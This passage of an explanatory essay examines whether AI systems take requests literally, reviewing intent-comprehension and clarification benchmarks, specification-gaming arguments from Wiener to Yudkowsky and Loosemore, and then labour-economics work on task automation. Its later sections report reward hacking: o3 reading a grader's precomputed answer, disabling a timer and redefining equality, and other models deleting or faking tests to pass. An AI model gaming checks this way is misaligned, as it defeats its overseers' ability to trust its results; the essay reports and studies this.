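People can ask for the same thing in many ways, and a model that understands the request should give much the same answer each time. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) measures this by splitting the variation in a model's answers into a part due to what the user wants, a part due to the wording, and a residual that remains even when the model gets the same prompt again.

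In this invented example, a model estimates how many minutes a bus journey takes, for two distances and two wordings of the question. The table gives its average answers.

| Distance | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| 20 km | 30 | 34 | 32 |

The overall average is 22 minutes. The average for each distance is 10 minutes from it, so distance contributes a variance of 10² = 100. Each wording is 2 minutes from the average for its distance, so wording contributes 2² = 4. If repeated answers to a single prompt have a variance of 96, the total variance is 200. Intent, represented here by distance, then accounts for 50 per cent of the variation, wording for 2 per cent, and the residual for 48 per cent.

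Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation questions about subjects such as travel, money and health. They made 12 versions of each question with different details, and reworded them by translating them through several languages and back into English. Across about 1.8 million answers, they found that intent explained roughly 20 per cent of the variation for the two smallest models, LLaMA 3B and 8B, and roughly 50 per cent for Gemma 12B, Gemma 27B and LLaMA 70B. The three larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and the 70B model did only slightly better overall than the 12B.

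All five models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. The study also defines intent narrowly. Its versions of a question differ in some stated detail, such as a distance or an income, so a model could score perfectly by reading the details carefully and still put Carlos on the manager's list. The measure does detect when a model's answers change because one customer writes more formally than another.

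### Following habit instead of the instruction

A model can also ignore a clear instruction because people rarely give one like it. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such instructions with 1,012 questions in English and Chinese. In one, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must get exactly five of ten easy questions right. Others require spelling mistakes, or code without comments. These instructions all conflict with training, in which developers usually reward answers that are correct, tidy and well explained.

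OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English questions, at 75.7 per cent. GPT-5 scored 73.7, Claude 4 Opus 67.2 and GPT-4.1 50.3. The weakest model, a small version of Qwen3, scored 30.4. Scores for a single kind of instruction varied even more. When told to give deliberately wrong answers, Claude 4 Opus scored 90 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero.

One kind of question in the test offers no correct option. An example describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, asks how many they make in 20 days, and offers the options 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The answer is 1,520, so a good reply points out that none of the options is right. Claude 4 Opus scored 30 per cent on questions like this and o3 scored 57. A model that picks the nearest option takes the instruction to choose too literally, since nobody who asks this wants a wrong number. The overall score therefore combines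 some overly literal mistakes with failures to follow the words on the other questions.

Models that reasoned before answering did better. The largest Qwen3 model scored 54 per cent on the English questions with reasoning and 40 without, and the gap was wider in Chinese. This result and the finding about "some" and "or" both fit the idea that extra reasoning makes models interpret requests more literally, though the two results come from quite different tests.

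Zhang and colleagues don't claim that people often want such things. They compare their questions to IQ test questions, which also rarely come up in daily life. The models are from 2025, and the scores are weak evidence of how often today's models ignore an ordinary request.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found that language models often gave a familiar interpretation without looking closely at the words. They missed changes of tense and alterations to well-known passages. In one question, somebody says they have a lot of backstory to tell, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend could mean "share it" or "leave it out". Gemini mentioned the alternative reading but dismissed it.

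### Why users may want a literal model

Developers have deliberately made some models more literal. In its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned that the model followed instructions more closely and literally than earlier ones, which had guessed more freely at what people intended. In its 2025 guidance for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that users who wanted the extra work earlier models did unasked might now have to request it. A user who asks for suggested changes to code, hoping the model will make them, may get only suggestions.

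A more literal model suits people who know exactly what they want. A lawyer who asks a model to correct the spelling in a contract doesn't want it to improve a clause. A company may run the same instructions on a million documents and feed the results to another program, which could break if the model adds a single friendly sentence outside the requested format. If the instructions leave something out, a literal model is likely to go wrong in the same way each time, and the company can fix that by adding a sentence. A model that guesses freely at what the company meant may be right more often, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

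Being more literal than its predecessors didn't make GPT-4.1 reliably literal, since it still failed about half of the questions in *Inverse IFEval*.

### Noticing that something is missing

Literal and intuitive models both need to recognize when an instruction doesn't contain enough information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested this with puzzles that have a known number of missing facts. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. It can ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. The question about gills is enough to identify a shark, but the model needs all three answers to identify a turtle, so it should plan for three questions.

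When the researchers asked models how many facts were missing from logic puzzles, the models almost never answered "zero". But when two or more were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. With exactly two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They were worse at identifying which facts they needed. No model chose the right set in more than 40 per cent of puzzles with two missing facts, or in more than 20 per cent with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

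The models could solve the logic puzzles once they had the missing facts, so they failed because they didn't ask for the right facts. A bad first question usually did little harm if the next one was good. More often, a model failed because it stopped asking questions too early. In medical problems, the order of the questions mattered too, because an early finding determines which examination is worth doing next.

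Huang and colleagues tested fairly recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, along with several small ones. But in the counting task, the researchers themselves raised the possibility that facts were missing, which a user with an incomplete request usually won't do.

### Coding agents that guess, ask or know

Programmers often give coding agents incomplete requests. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 bug reports that experts had judged to be short of information, and found that 65 per cent didn't make clear what had gone wrong. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 real problem reports from software projects. They compared how agents did with the full report, with the vague version and no way to ask questions, and with the vague version and instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report.

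Every model did worst when it had to guess and best with the full report. Asking questions raised success by up to 74 per cent compared with guessing. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its performance with full reports, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

That experiment required the models to ask questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full and vague reports and let the models decide whether to ask, the results were much worse. The table shows the share of vague reports that each model failed to ask about, under a neutral prompt and under one stressing that questions were critical to success. The last column shows the share of full reports that it asked about anyway under the stronger prompt.

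| Model | Failed to ask, neutral prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen 3 Coder was about as good at fixing software as Claude Sonnet 4, but it never chose to ask. Llama asked about nearly everything under the stronger prompt, whether or not anything was missing. Only the two Sonnet models were much good at telling the vague reports from the full ones. Skill at a task therefore seems fairly separate from noticing missing information, as GPT-5.1's silence with Lisa also suggests. *SWE-Clar* (2026) reflects this by scoring the finished software separately from how well the agent clarified what the client wanted.

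When the Sonnet models asked questions, they searched the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. They averaged about four questions, while Qwen 3 Coder averaged six and got slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better at asking. The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one, and some models may have seen the original problems in training, which would make them look better at guessing than they were. People can also help by choosing what to include in a request. *RealSWE* (2026) recommends describing the desired behaviour when asking for a bug fix and giving the reason when asking for a new feature.

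### When the user doesn't know either

Asking the user doesn't help if they don't have the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to make the program retry them. The shop's records, which the owner hasn't looked at but the agent can, show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does what the owner says will therefore charge customers twice.

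People often seem to leave necessary details out of their instructions. In 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the opening instructions left out something that proved necessary. An agent could have worked out about half of the useful details added later from the project itself.

They then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements, and ran agents on them under three conditions. In the first, the agent got an incomplete instruction and was told to treat it as complete and infer nothing. In the second, it got the same instruction but had to treat it as evidence of what was needed, and could inspect the project and ask questions. In the third, the instruction stated all five requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which four of the models met all five requirements on the first attempt.

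| Model | Incomplete, infer nothing | Incomplete, treat as evidence | Complete instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 81.3 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 81.3 |

All eight leading models scored between 53 and 67 percentage points lower when given the incomplete instruction. Four smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families did badly even with complete instructions, mostly because they got stuck in loops or ran out of room for text, so their results are weak evidence of how well they understand users. Feedback helped the leading models only partly. After four attempts, with a simulated user describing what had gone wrong each time, MiMo had completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 29.7 per cent.

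Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25 of them, the agent had substituted its own rule for one documented in the project. In another 21, the agent's test run showed the problem, but none of its changes fixed it.

Liu and colleagues made the tasks deliberately hard. They used AI agents to remove most of the requirements from the instructions, and people then checked that each one was still discoverable. Missing a single requirement also counts as failing the whole task, so counting the requirements met gives a fairer picture of what the agents inferred. On average, the incomplete instructions stated or implied about 14 per cent of a task's five requirements (none in 39 per cent of tasks, one in 50 per cent and two in 11 per cent). Agents that treated those instructions as evidence met between 42 and 69 per cent of the requirements on their first attempt.

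Some of that was luck or ordinary good practice, because even the agents that had to infer nothing met between 26 and 50 per cent. But treating the instruction as evidence added between 16 and 34 percentage points for each of the eight models. That is hard to reconcile with step 4 of the argument, that computers are effective only where people have spelled the task out. Spelling it out still made a large difference, raising the same eight models to between 84 and 94 per cent.

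## Can a capable machine take its goal literally?

The coding agents that got incomplete instructions fell short because they missed things their users wanted. A machine can also fully achieve the wrong objective. Suppose the shop manager tells a system to get next year's unpaid bills as low as possible. The system would fail at this objective if it overlooked a way to reduce them. But it could achieve the objective by refusing credit to everyone, which would reduce unpaid bills to zero and might put the shop out of business.

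Under the five-step argument, a machine is effective only if it produces what the person wanted, so both of these systems are ineffective. But the one that refuses all credit may be very capable, meaning good at achieving whatever objective it has. Step 4 (computers are effective only where people have spelled the task out) sounds reassuring partly because people take "ineffective" to mean incompetent.

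### When a better search gives a worse result

The manager cares about unpaid bills because they reduce profit. Here are four policies the shop could adopt, with invented results for the year.

| Policy | Unpaid bills | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present credit limits | £10,000 | £60,000 |
| Lower the limits of customers who pay late | £4,000 | £70,000 |
| Demand a large deposit on every credit sale | £1,000 | £30,000 |
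| Refuse all credit | £0 | −£5,000 |

A simple system that considers only the first two policies will lower late payers' credit limits, which is also the best choice for the manager. A better system also considers deposits and chooses them, which reduces profit to £30,000. The best system refuses all credit because that gives the lowest possible figure, and the shop makes a loss.

All three systems take the objective literally, and the more capable ones do more damage. Unpaid bills were a decent guide to profit among the policies the manager had in mind, but a poor guide among other policies. Making profit the objective instead would fix the problem in this table. But a capable system might then find that it can increase profit by misleading customers about interest charges, which the manager hadn't thought to rule out either.

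### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Wiener's 1960 article, which provoked Samuel's reply about genies, contains an early version of this warning. Wiener argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them "both effective and dangerous". He rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people didn't put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it does.

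He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a push-button war. Such a machine couldn't learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, which people score by rules. If the rules for victory didn't match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

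His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with well-made bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener noticed that many old stories assume that magic grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man uses a talisman that grants three wishes to ask for £200. An official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son. The company doesn't admit responsibility but is sending £200 as consolation. The man wishes for his son to come back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his last wish to make it go away. The paw grants every wish, but the man didn't say where the money should come from.

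Wiener thought things could get that far, even though a factory owner could visit the warehouse, because machines work much faster than people can follow. He compared the people in charge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they can't sense the position of their bodies. Even a working off switch is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they can't easily interrupt should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

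Wiener had no real disaster to cite, and his evidence that machines could surpass their makers came mostly from checkers programs like Samuel's. But the failure in his bottle factory example doesn't require much intelligence, only a badly chosen objective, a fast process and an inattentive owner.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave the wish story a more mathematical form in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The essay describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner sets it for heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads, because the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails. The device can also make some outcomes more likely than others by resetting them less often.

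In the story, your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you can't go in to fetch her. The Pump doesn't understand English, so you hold up her photograph and set the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism clearer.

| What happens | Chance without the Pump | Chance that the Pump lets it stand |
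|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Somebody carries her out to the street | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres | 0.1% | 1 in 10 |

To find the new probabilities, multiply the two chances in each row and compare the results. They are about 0.0000009 for staying inside, 0.00001 for the rescue and 0.0001 for the explosion. The explosion's share of the total is

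0.0001 / (0.0000009 + 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.90

The Pump has raised the chance of an explosion from one in a thousand to nine in ten, although nobody asked for an explosion and the device does not have the goal of harming your mother.

You could forbid explosions, but then your mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky added more considerations, such as burns, terror, and a family dog that dies fetching help, and concluded that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality". Like Nora's instructions for making tea, the list always has gaps. Nora's guest fills them with what Nora would want, but the Pump fills them with anything that gets your mother further away.

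Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for less capable devices. A dispatcher who can only choose which fire engine to send could safely use a crude rule, such as minimizing the time until the first one arrives, because none of the choices would blow up the building. The danger comes from combining a crude objective with a very wide choice of means, as in the shop.

### No ghost to review the instructions

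In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky challenged the assumption that an intelligent machine would notice that its objective was silly, asking where this noticing would come from. He repeated anecdotes from people who had taught beginners to program. In one, a student's program printed the totals for some apples and carrots before calculating them, so it always printed zeros. When his tutor explained this, the student protested that the right order was logical and that the computer should rearrange the lines.

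This is Pea's "superbug", the belief in a hidden mind that interprets the program. Yudkowsky thought that people made the same mistake about AI by imagining a ghost inside the machine that reads the instructions and decides whether to follow them. He argued that "the program is the AI". A machine will reconsider its objective only if something in its program, or something it has learned by running that program, makes it do so.

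One reader commented that the student should have used a functional programming language, in which the computer could work out the order itself. So the student was right about what a computer could do, but only because somebody could design a language that did it.

Yudkowsky argued that a machine's good intentions would have to follow from its code, just as good moves did for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He wasn't claiming that programmers must write out every decision, and he pointed out that Deep Blue made better moves than its programmers could have given it.

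### Could a machine be so clever and so stupid?

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagined a Golem Genie that has both "superpower" and "literalness". It can reshape reality and reach its goals by methods nobody expects, but it recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with trillions of digital minds, each repeating one pleasant experience.

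Critics have found this combination absurd. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already objected in 2006 to a similar scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which people train an AI to recognize smiling human faces and give it the goal of producing them. Once powerful enough, the AI covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard argued that it would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

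Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quoted this exchange and took Hibbard's side. The nanny is an AI told to make people happy, which decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore observed that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he found it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

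He traced the idea to an assumption he called the "doctrine of logical infallibility". A machine that follows the doctrine may reach uncertain conclusions, such as that the drip is probably the best plan. But once it has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have led to a foolish one, even if its programmers protest that nobody wants the drip.

Loosemore argued that a highly intelligent machine couldn't take its goal literally. It would know that an abstract concept such as happiness matches the world only loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its calculations short when time runs out. It would therefore know that it makes mistakes while acting as if it couldn't make any, and he thought this contradiction was too blatant for an intelligent system to tolerate.

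He thought the alarming scenarios assumed a machine that stores its knowledge as symbols with clear meanings, combines them by logic, and chooses whatever best satisfies an explicit statement of its goal. He proposed a different design, "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a system might link happiness to smiling, but also to freedom, variety and what people say they want. The drip would satisfy the link to smiling and violate most of the others. The machine's motives would work the same way, so one badly worded goal couldn't determine what it did.

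Loosemore noted that nobody had built a logical machine with human-level intelligence, whereas the world's population of about seven billion people were all swarm relaxation intelligences. He predicted that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation intelligence.

His criticism is strong. Today's language models are neural networks, which are much closer to his design than to the one he attacked. A machine that can outwit people also has to predict them, and it could hardly do that without knowing that they would hate the drip. And a machine that makes such a gross mistake about a simple request might also make gross mistakes when people try to switch it off.

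But knowing that you make mistakes doesn't tell you what counts as one. The system that minimizes unpaid bills could check its forecasts, doubt its own reasoning, ask for a second opinion, and still refuse all credit, because that reduces unpaid bills to zero, the lowest possible figure. This would be a mistake only if its objective were to do what the manager wants. The example of seven billion people isn't entirely reassuring either, since a swindler can understand exactly what his victim wants and still cheat him.

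Loosemore suggested building in a part that compares the machine's goals with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers first would do that without checking. This is a good answer if checking is a fixed condition on everything the machine does, but a poor one if the programmers' approval is only another number for the machine to raise.

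### Understanding a wish and being built to fulfil it

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had replied in 2013 to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument, with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. His argument depends on programmers giving a machine its objective at the start, when it understands very little. The machine may later understand them better than they understand themselves, but it will use that understanding to pursue the objective it already has.

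One possible fix is to tell the machine to drop its original values once it can understand better ones. In a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Bensinger argued that somebody would have to program this instruction too, before any part of the program could interpret the words.

Barnett also quotes MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which compares such a machine to humans. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Understanding the process that made them doesn't change what they want. The comparison is imperfect, as the agenda partly acknowledges, because natural selection has no intentions and never tried to explain itself.

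Bensinger's reply shows that a machine can understand a request without carrying it out, but not that a capable machine will do something else. The reply also depends on people setting the objective before the machine has learned much.

Seth Herd's *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) questions that order. Herd was responding to a public debate in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the phrase "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", which he credits to Loosemore. Mitchell rejected the idea that an AI told to fix climate change might decide to eliminate humanity, because a machine smarter than people would understand why they had made the request. Herd agreed with Bensinger that understanding a request doesn't give a machine the goal of carrying it out, but he thought Loosemore and Mitchell were partly right.

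According to Herd, early writers feared that a learning machine might suddenly become too clever to control, so they assumed people had to specify its goals before it started learning. Neural networks have turned out to improve fairly predictably, at least below human level, so developers can pause training once a network has a usable concept of what people want, and then make that concept its goal.

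Training on human feedback already works a little like this. A limited number of human judgements has a wide effect because the model has already learned the concepts behind them. Herd preferred two other plans. One is to give an agent built on a language model its goals in ordinary English. The other, from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is to have a network represent an idea such as human flourishing, see which of its units are active, and make the part that evaluates plans favour that pattern.

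Herd admitted that these plans would produce only a loose match with human values, and that further learning might undo it. He kept part of Loosemore's argument, holding that a machine's understanding can help make it do what people want, provided that people connect that understanding to its goals.

### Four possible outcomes

Whether a machine works out what somebody meant is separate from whether it does what they meant, so there are four possible combinations. The table illustrates them with Carlos, who bought nothing, and the original request to raise the credit limit of customers who never paid late.

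| | Does what the manager meant | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Works out what the manager meant** | Realizes that Carlos doesn't qualify and leaves his limit alone | Realizes that Carlos doesn't qualify, but raises his limit because its score depends on the number of limits it raises |
| **Doesn't work out what the manager meant** | Leaves Carlos's limit alone only because his record failed to load | Raises Carlos's limit because he has no late payments |

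The programmers' saying describes a machine that doesn't understand what you mean and so doesn't do it. Hibbard and Loosemore argued that a supremely capable machine wouldn't have this problem, because it would understand the request. Bensinger argued that it might understand the request and still not do what you meant.

### Barnett's argument from language models

Barnett thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, belonged mostly in the top left. It generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to moral questions.

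He took this as evidence against part of what MIRI had been saying. He accepted that its researchers had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. But he argued that, besides worrying about how to make a machine care about those values, they had expected it to be hard to specify a function that rates any outcome as well as an ordinary person could. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room because its goal, a full cauldron, leaves out everything else he cares about. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes.

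Barnett replied that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the missing function. He didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron. He said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values.

The replies mostly returned to that last point. As Soares remembered it, people had always expected that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know about their values, and that the hard part would be making it care. Bensinger conceded, though, that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that it was about how much information human values contain, and had never been about what an AI could understand. He said the amount of information matters for getting a machine to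 want the right things.

One reviewer of Barnett's post called Yudkowsky's denial implausible and thought opinion had changed since 2007, when it had seemed impossible to safely extract human values into a usable form. Herd judged the post important but badly executed, and Barnett later agreed that he had been careless with his wording. He restated his point more simply, saying that many people around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a stated goal to a rigid extreme, and that language models usually don't treat instructions that way.

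This is largely right about how models handle everyday requests, and it fits their high success rates with Pragmatic Pia's incomplete instructions. It is less clear whether it holds beyond such requests. A model's judgement might be good enough for ordinary outcomes but have flaws that a powerful search for high-scoring plans would find, just as the shop's best system found the flaw in counting unpaid bills. GPT-4 also came out before developers began to rely heavily on training with tasks that a program can score.

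### Models that game a task and admit it

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. When a model does this to get a higher score or reward, researchers often call it reward hacking. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found many cases in 2025 when it gave models programming and AI research tasks.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation, and a scoring program would time it and compare its result with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so it appeared to take almost no time. In another run, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison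 with its answer came out true.

Nobody had specified how to do any of this. The solutions were unusual and technically skilled, which makes it hard to argue that a machine is helpless whenever people haven't told it the steps.

When METR asked o3 whether its plan in the timing task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably said its actions matched what the user wanted, so it didn't always recognize the problem. METR contrasted o3 with an older AI that found a way to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without racing properly. That system knew nothing about boats or races and couldn't have known what its designers intended. It belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, while o3's solution to the timing task belongs in the top right.

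What a model says afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, because it might recognize cheating only when asked. METR had some better evidence. It gave OpenAI a program for detecting plans to cheat, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and shared 25 examples. In the cases the program had flagged, the reasoning closely matched the strategies o3 described openly.

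METR found gaming in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad collection of software tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30 per cent, on a smaller set of AI research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task. The research tasks were probably harder, and the model could see exactly how they were scored. METR warned that it may have missed some cases, but the 0.7 per cent figure indicates that o3 usually did the work.

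METR also tried telling o3 more plainly what METR wanted. It asked o3 to speed up a program that trains a language model, and ran each version of the prompt 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
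| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is only two runs, so the table can't show whether any of the additions helped or harmed. But none of them came close to solving the problem. If o3 had simply misunderstood the task, telling it to use the intended methods should have made a large difference.

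The model may still have treated the task as a puzzle in which clever tricks were welcome, and METR thought the appeal to Alzheimer's research was contrived enough for o3 to see through. Humans who attempted METR's tasks with money at stake almost never cheated in these ways, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late.

METR attributed these tricks to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finding loopholes in the scoring. Nobody wrote a disastrous goal into o3, but training may have given it a habit of pursuing high scores that sometimes overrode its understanding of what the user wanted.

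### Later results

In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a programmer repeated part of METR's experiment, using another language model to judge the results, and found that o3 gamed the training task in all ten runs. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the finished model didn't help, and neither did rewriting the whole prompt for clarity. When the programmer added a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 gamed the task in only three runs out of ten.

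The warning added no information about the task, and the clarifications that did add information had no effect. This again suggests that o3's gaming wasn't caused by misunderstanding, although ten runs of one task is a very small test. The gaming returned when the programmer rewrote the prompt as a casual request from a colleague going to lunch.

Other models have the same problem as o3. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, including some that didn't involve programming, and found that every model gamed specifications. Grok 4 did it most and Claude models least. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming, and the countermeasures tested reduced it but did not eliminate it.

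*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of whether models seek power while managing computers, found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini gamed their tasks far more often than the other models did. GPT-5.2 failed for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script that tested the server. GPT-5 mini couldn't build SQLite, a database program, so it read the tests and wrote a fake version that gave the expected answers. These models gamed their tasks after failing to do them honestly, so the same run could show that a model was bad at the real task and good at passing the test.

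Sometimes the people who wrote the task are partly to blame. *EvilGenie* (2025) identified nine programming problems whose descriptions didn't determine the output that the tests expected. In some cases the expected output was arbitrary, or the tests contradicted the description. Models gamed these problems much more often than the clear ones. People could disagree about what a user would want from a model that can't pass the tests honestly, so these cases don't clearly belong in either row of the table.

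There is some evidence for the odd bottom left cell, in which a system misunderstands but still does what people want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models into simple text-based worlds that gave them a visible score, while the researchers kept a hidden score for what they wanted. In several of these worlds, the models earned high visible scores and low hidden ones. Further reinforcement learning didn't fix this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models settled on strategies that raised the visible score before they had found the safe ones, and prompting them to explore more didn't solve the problem.

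One of the worlds tests whether an agent will let people interrupt it. Models got high hidden scores there and appeared to behave safely, but on closer inspection they had misunderstood how the world worked, and a model that understood it better might have behaved worse.

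## How much work can be handed to machines that must be instructed

A system that sometimes exploits loopholes in its task or misreads a request can still be worth paying for if it does enough of its work correctly. Step 4 (computers are effective only where people have spelled the task out) and step 5 (so their independent effect on society stays small) are therefore partly claims about how much of the world's work such machines can do. Economists were studying that question before language models existed.

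### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) treats a job as a set of tasks and asks which of them a computer could do. It calls a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and "nonroutine" if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. A task can be dull or frequent without being routine in this sense. Many people drive through city traffic every day, but in 2003 nobody could write down rules for doing it.

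They expected cheap computers to affect each kind of task differently.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Keeping accounts, connecting telephone calls: computers replace people | Solving new problems, managing a team: computers make people more productive |
| **Manual work** | Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line: computers replace people | Driving through city traffic: computers make little difference |

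Their model reduces this to one equation:

Q = (L + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, L is routine work by people, C is routine work by computers, and N is nonroutine work, which only people can do. β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the nonroutine work matters. L and C are added together on the assumption that computers can replace people perfectly in routine tasks.

Suppose β is 1/2 and a unit of output sells for £1. If a unit of computing costs 50p, firms use one unit of routine work for every unit of nonroutine work, and both kinds pay 50p a unit. Then the price of computing halves. People doing routine work can't charge more than computing costs, so their pay falls to 25p a unit. Firms now use four units of routine work for every unit of nonroutine work, which makes nonroutine work more valuable and raises its pay to £1 a unit. Some people who can do both will switch to nonroutine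 work, and computers will supply all the extra routine work.

So the model assumes something very close to step 4, but step 5 is still false. In the model, a machine that can only follow explicit rules halves some people's pay and doubles other people's.

### American jobs from 1960 to 1998

The ideal test would compare two identical economies, with computing becoming cheap in only one. Autor and colleagues instead used the US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Examiners had observed people at work and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales, such as how much planning or finger dexterity the work requires. Autor and colleagues combined these ratings with census and survey data on who held which jobs, and ranked the jobs on each scale so that the 1960 average was 50 out of 100.

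Between 1970 and 1998, the average rose by 11.5 points for managing and dealing with people and by 6.8 points for analytical work. It fell by 8.7 points for routine information work and by 4.3 points for routine manual work, both of which had been growing in the 1960s. The changes were concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest, and industries with more routine work in 1960 tended to adopt computers more. Autor and colleagues estimated that the model could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

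The ratings are crude. Finger dexterity, for example, stands for routine manual work, although surgeons need it too. Industries' shares of routine work in 1960 explained only about a tenth of the variation in their later computer use. But the timing fits, and Autor and colleagues found similar changes among men and women and at every level of education, so the growing number of women and graduates in the workforce probably wasn't the main cause.

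### Large effects without understanding

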